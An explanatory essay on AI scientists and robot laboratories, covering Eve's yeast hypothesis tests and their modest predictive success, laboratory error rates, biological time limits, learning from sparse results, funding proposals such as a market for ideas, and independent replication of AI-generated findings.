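An AI reviewer can rerun an analysis overnight, but testing whether a drug kills a cell takes a physical experiment. Robots can now run many of the simpler experiments around the clock. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses the term "self-driving laboratory" for a system that chooses, runs and analyses experiments within a fixed area. If the system also forms hypotheses and revises them afterwards, he calls it an AI scientist. King's group built two early examples. Adam studied yeast genes, with results published in 2009, and Eve searched for drugs.

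### How Eve tests an idea about yeast

In June 2026 the group published a study of a new version of Eve, based at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, that uses language models. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe how it works. One of its hypotheses, about lithium, went through these steps:

1. Software searched a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast and wrote the patterns it found as logical rules. One rule picked out strains that grow poorly in lithium.
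2. A statistical model compared the rules with amino acid measurements from 4,678 strains, each missing one gene. Strains that fitted the lithium rule tended to contain little arginine, an amino acid.
3. If a lack of arginine makes yeast sensitive to lithium, extra arginine should protect it. The system chose this as the test, with another amino acid, alanine, as the control.
4. One AI agent drafted several experimental plans and a second picked the best. After a person had checked the plan for safety, a third agent turned it into instructions for the robots.
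5. Robots filled a plate of small wells, grew the yeast for 20 hours and measured its growth. They then analysed the contents of the cells.
6. Software calculated whether arginine had changed the effect of lithium, and whether alanine had done the same.

Lithium cut growth by about 85%. The extra arginine got into the cells but hardly helped them. Low arginine and sensitivity to lithium occur together in the data, but something else may cause both.

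### What the nine tests found

The rules produced 1,933 hypotheses. Brunnsåker and colleagues examined eight of them, plus a ninth that the system formed from an earlier result. Eight of the nine needed new experiments.

| Supplement and source of stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate, spermine | Lower | Lower |
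| Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | Higher |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | Lower |
| Lysine, concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine, lithium | Higher | No clear change |
| Proline, lactic acid | Higher | No clear change |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid (the follow-up) | Higher | Higher |
| Proline, formic acid (stored data) | Lower | No clear change |

Three of the nine predictions were right, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%. Six of the supplements had a clear effect, but only three of those effects went in the predicted direction, as many as one would expect from guessing the direction at random. The team therefore found several interactions, some of them apparently new, but little evidence that the system can predict them. They also didn't test any low-ranked hypotheses for comparison.

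Each hypothesis was that the supplement would build up inside the cells and that this would change their resistance. Only the arginine and caffeine experiment confirmed both parts. In the follow-up experiment, aminoadipate protected the yeast from formic acid as predicted, but its level inside the cells fell. Even the caffeine result is not clear-cut, because the alanine control also made caffeine more harmful, though by less.

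Chalmers announced the work in September under the headline *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026). Wik also quotes King as saying that people remain essential for setting priorities and for ethical oversight. Brunnsåker and colleagues are more careful, writing that "the workflow is not fully automated". People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates between machines, carried files between computers that were not connected, and reviewed every plan for safety. *Efficient discovery of new medicine formulations using a semi-self-driven robotic formulator* calls this kind of arrangement "semi-self-driving".

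The robots also have a backlog. Each hypothesis needs its own plate, so at one plate a day Eve would take more than five years to test all 1,933. More equipment would shorten that time, but reusing stored results may help more. The ninth question needed no new experiment because proline had already served as the control in a test with formic acid. The database also keeps failed predictions, which Co-Scientist mostly cannot find in published papers.

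### From yeast to drugs

Yeast is one of the easiest organisms to study with automated experiments, but Eve has also done early drug research. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* describes how Eve first tests a random sample from a collection of compounds. Eve then retests the promising compounds several times at different doses, which removes many false positives. AI uses the confirmed results to choose which of the remaining compounds to test, so Eve does not have to test the whole collection.

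Eve's best-known result concerns triclosan, an antimicrobial ingredient in some toothpastes. *Genesis* (2024) reports that triclosan blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites, including a drug-resistant form of the enzyme. It also reports that Eve's way of choosing compounds outperformed standard screening in an economic model. The model covers only the search for a starting compound, not the far more expensive tests that follow.

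### What goes wrong overnight

Berkeley's A-Lab, which makes new materials rather than drugs, illustrates the problems with robot laboratories. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that it works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a missing ingredient can stop the whole system. It then alerts a graduate student, who may try to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras.

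*Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* says that robots make handling errors fairly often and that people sometimes load supplies in the wrong place. Many automated workflows are nevertheless designed as if every step will succeed. Small error rates add up over a long experiment. If each of an experiment's 50 steps works 99% of the time, only 61% of runs will finish without an error, compared with 95% if each step works 99.9% of the time.

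When a robot makes a mistake, it may stop and lose a night's work, or carry on and produce a false result. For example, if it delivers half the intended dose, a useful drug may appear not to work. Eve's software discards wells with abnormal growth curves, and about a third of the samples in its chemical analysis were only for quality control. These precautions can catch a bad well or a drifting instrument, but they are much less likely to catch a mislabelled bottle, because it affects every well in the same way.

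The A-Lab's most serious problem was interpreting its results. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days, and this speed left people with more claims to check. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected.

### Waiting times that robots cannot shorten

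Robots can run more experiments at once, but they cannot make cells divide or mice age faster. Suppose a study needs 18 months for mice to age and two months of staff time. Even if robots did the staff's work instantly, the study would only shorten from 20 months to 18, as Amdahl's law predicts. With enough cages, the laboratory could test 100 compounds in those 18 months. That would help with a backlog of separate ideas, but not with a project in which each experiment depends on the result of the last.

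*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out two further limits on human trials. Researchers may randomly assign patients to treatments only when experts are unsure which treatment is better, and the number of volunteers is limited. AI could make recruitment harder by proposing treatments for ever narrower groups of patients. For example, Rentosertib's Phase III trial will have about 320 patients. If researchers had to answer its main question separately for eight subtypes of the disease, they would have an average of only about 40 patients per subtype.

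Robot laboratories are therefore most useful for questions that a short, standard test can answer, such as whether a protein binds its target, whether a chemical slows the growth of a certain cell, or whether two drugs work better together. They are much less useful for questions about ageing, chronic disease or rare side effects.

For the short tests, extra capacity could also improve the evidence on how well AI ranks ideas. Robots could test low-ranked and random ideas alongside an AI's top-ranked ones, a comparison that Co-Scientist's cell experiments lacked.

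### Learning from few, late and unreliable results

A closed loop, in which each result shapes the next experiment, should help an AI system make better suggestions over time. Zitnik says that in biomedicine this loop is "still often anecdotal". Results there are sparse, noisy and delayed. A system that gets a result every two days can learn from about 180 rounds of experiments a year. If each round takes six months in mice, it can learn from only two, and either result may be wrong.

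Current language models learn from experiments, but not very well. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested them on CRISPR screens, which alter many genes to find the ones that matter for a particular process. The models had to choose which genes to test next. All of them did worse when the researchers hid which of the genes already tested were hits, so they must have been using that information. But a system trained specifically to learn from such results gained considerably more from them and outperformed all the models. An earlier study found that feedback made little difference to several AI agents, so whether feedback helps may depend on the model.

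In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that stick to a chosen target. Tests against several targets showed that many of the designs also stuck to the wrong ones. The agents traced the problem to certain patterns in the DNA, switched to other families of shapes and made the designs selective again. This is a convincing example of learning from a failure, but the team chose aptamers partly because the tests are fast and also give information about designs that fail, two advantages that most drug research lacks.

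Zitnik proposes that AI review hypotheses as results arrive and keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Scientists would still choose the experiments. Eve's database is a small working version of such a record, though Eve's software chose most of the hypotheses to test. Keeping the record should cost little compared with the experiments. It would mainly stop laboratories from repeating failures, and would not increase their capacity.

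### Who would pay for the tests, and who would choose them?

Google DeepMind's July 2026 essay *Conjecture Machines* focuses on testing capacity. It proposes that governments invest in public laboratories that rent bench space or machine time to researchers with computer-generated ideas to test. It also proposes public funding for robot laboratories, possibly run as shared national facilities. Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and it pays independent scientists to test ideas they develop with Co-Scientist. The company clearly stands to benefit from public funding, because Co-Scientist is more useful if somebody else pays to test its ideas. But the shortage of testing capacity is real, and public laboratories could test ideas from any source.

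Governments have begun to pay for shared automated laboratories. The US National Science Foundation is giving 20 teams $380 million over four years to build a network of them that scientists can use remotely. The Astera Institute, a philanthropy, is adding more than $20 million, partly to get data and results published quickly. *AI, agentic models and lab automation for scientific discovery* cites proposals to combine shared laboratories with publicly funded computing credits, so that a few rich institutions do not hold most of the capacity.

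The NSF grants average $4.75 million per team per year. That would pay for about 90 experiments at the cancer replication project's cost of $53,000 each, or nearly 1,300 at the Brazilian project's $3,700. To save money, a robot laboratory would have to run more experiments of a comparable kind on the same budget. The comparison is rough, since the grants also cover new equipment and methods, and many of the teams do not work in biomedicine.

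A smaller British programme is testing what AI scientists can do with real experiments. ARIA's *AI Scientist* (2026) reports that the agency, which funds ambitious research for the UK government, chose 12 projects from 245 applications. It doubled the programme's budget to £6 million, an average of £500,000 per project. ARIA says each project lasts nine months and must attempt one problem that its system should solve and one where it will probably struggle. Requiring the harder problem is a good idea, because funders learn little about where a system fails if they see it attempt only easy tasks.

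More capacity still leaves someone to decide whose ideas get tested. At shared facilities, scientists usually apply for time and experts rank their proposals. If AI multiplies the number of proposals, those experts will have a backlog of their own. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests using a market instead:

1. An AI system registers its idea with a time stamp, which proves who had it first.
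2. Other AI systems bet on whether the idea is sound and practical, and their bets set its price.
3. A laboratory buys a licence to test the idea.
4. If the idea works, its originator automatically receives a payment.

AI systems would also bid for laboratory time. They could bid for a package that includes the chemicals, since an hour on an instrument is useless without them. Part of the originator's income would be held back until an independent laboratory, paid from a separate bounty, had replicated the result.

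A market could sort many ideas quickly, but it would favour those that make money. Suppose a test costs $20,000 and each of two ideas has a one in ten chance of working. The first would earn $1 million if it worked, and the second, a treatment for a disease of poor countries, would earn $100,000. Their expected earnings are $100,000 and $10,000, so only the first is worth testing. If a charity promised an extra $150,000 for success, the second idea's expected earnings would rise to $25,000, more than the test costs. The proposal includes guaranteed payments of this kind, but somebody outside the market would have to decide which diseases deserve them.

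| Proposal | Main cost | Who chooses the tests | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facilities and funded experiments (Google DeepMind) | Buildings, robots and staff; $380 million for the NSF network | Funders, expert panels and scientists | Yes, on a limited scale |
| A continuous record of hypotheses and results (Zitnik) | Software and data entry, besides the experiments | Scientists | In part, as in Eve's database |
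| A market for ideas and laboratory time (*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*) | Each test, plus building and policing the market | Bidders, with subsidies for neglected problems | Only some parts |

People have tried parts of the market, including human prediction markets that forecast whether published experiments would replicate. It is much less certain that AI systems could do the same for untested ideas, because they may make the same mistakes as one another, as AI reviewers do. Shared public facilities are the safer investment for now, because laboratories need more capacity however funders choose experiments.

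### Can a laboratory check its own AI's ideas?

An experiment can provide an independent check on an AI system's idea even if the same system designs the test and analyses the result, because the system does not control how the cells respond. Most of Eve's predictions failed in Eve's own experiments, which would be unlikely if the system could confirm whatever it expected. In this respect, a physical test is better than a second language model's assessment.

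The AI can still influence the result by choosing the dose, control and analysis. Using the same statistical method for every hypothesis, as Eve does, removes some of this freedom. Laboratory mistakes are harder to remove because repeating a test may not reveal them, as when ten wells filled from the same wrong bottle give similar results.

In the earlier example, where 10% of the tested hypotheses were true, 97% of those that passed two independent tests were true. Now suppose that three percentage points of the 5% false-positive rate come from faults that recur whenever the same laboratory repeats the test. Only about 70% of the hypotheses that pass twice in that laboratory will be true. Robots make it easy to repeat a test in the same laboratory, but repeating it in a different one provides much better evidence.

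Some teams already check robot results in a second way. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* reports that manual experiments later confirmed the conclusions of the robot Adam. In *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, two teams ran related but different protocols when the robot Eve tested 74 published statements about breast cancer cells. In GALILEO, a system described in *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) that searches for protein-like drugs, people follow the robots' screening with hands-on experiments.

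Testing every idea in a second laboratory would be wasteful. A laboratory can use its own robots to discard weak candidates, then send the few important ones that remain to a different laboratory. The second laboratory should receive coded samples, so that its staff and software have no access to the AI's prediction, and it should be paid the same whatever it finds.
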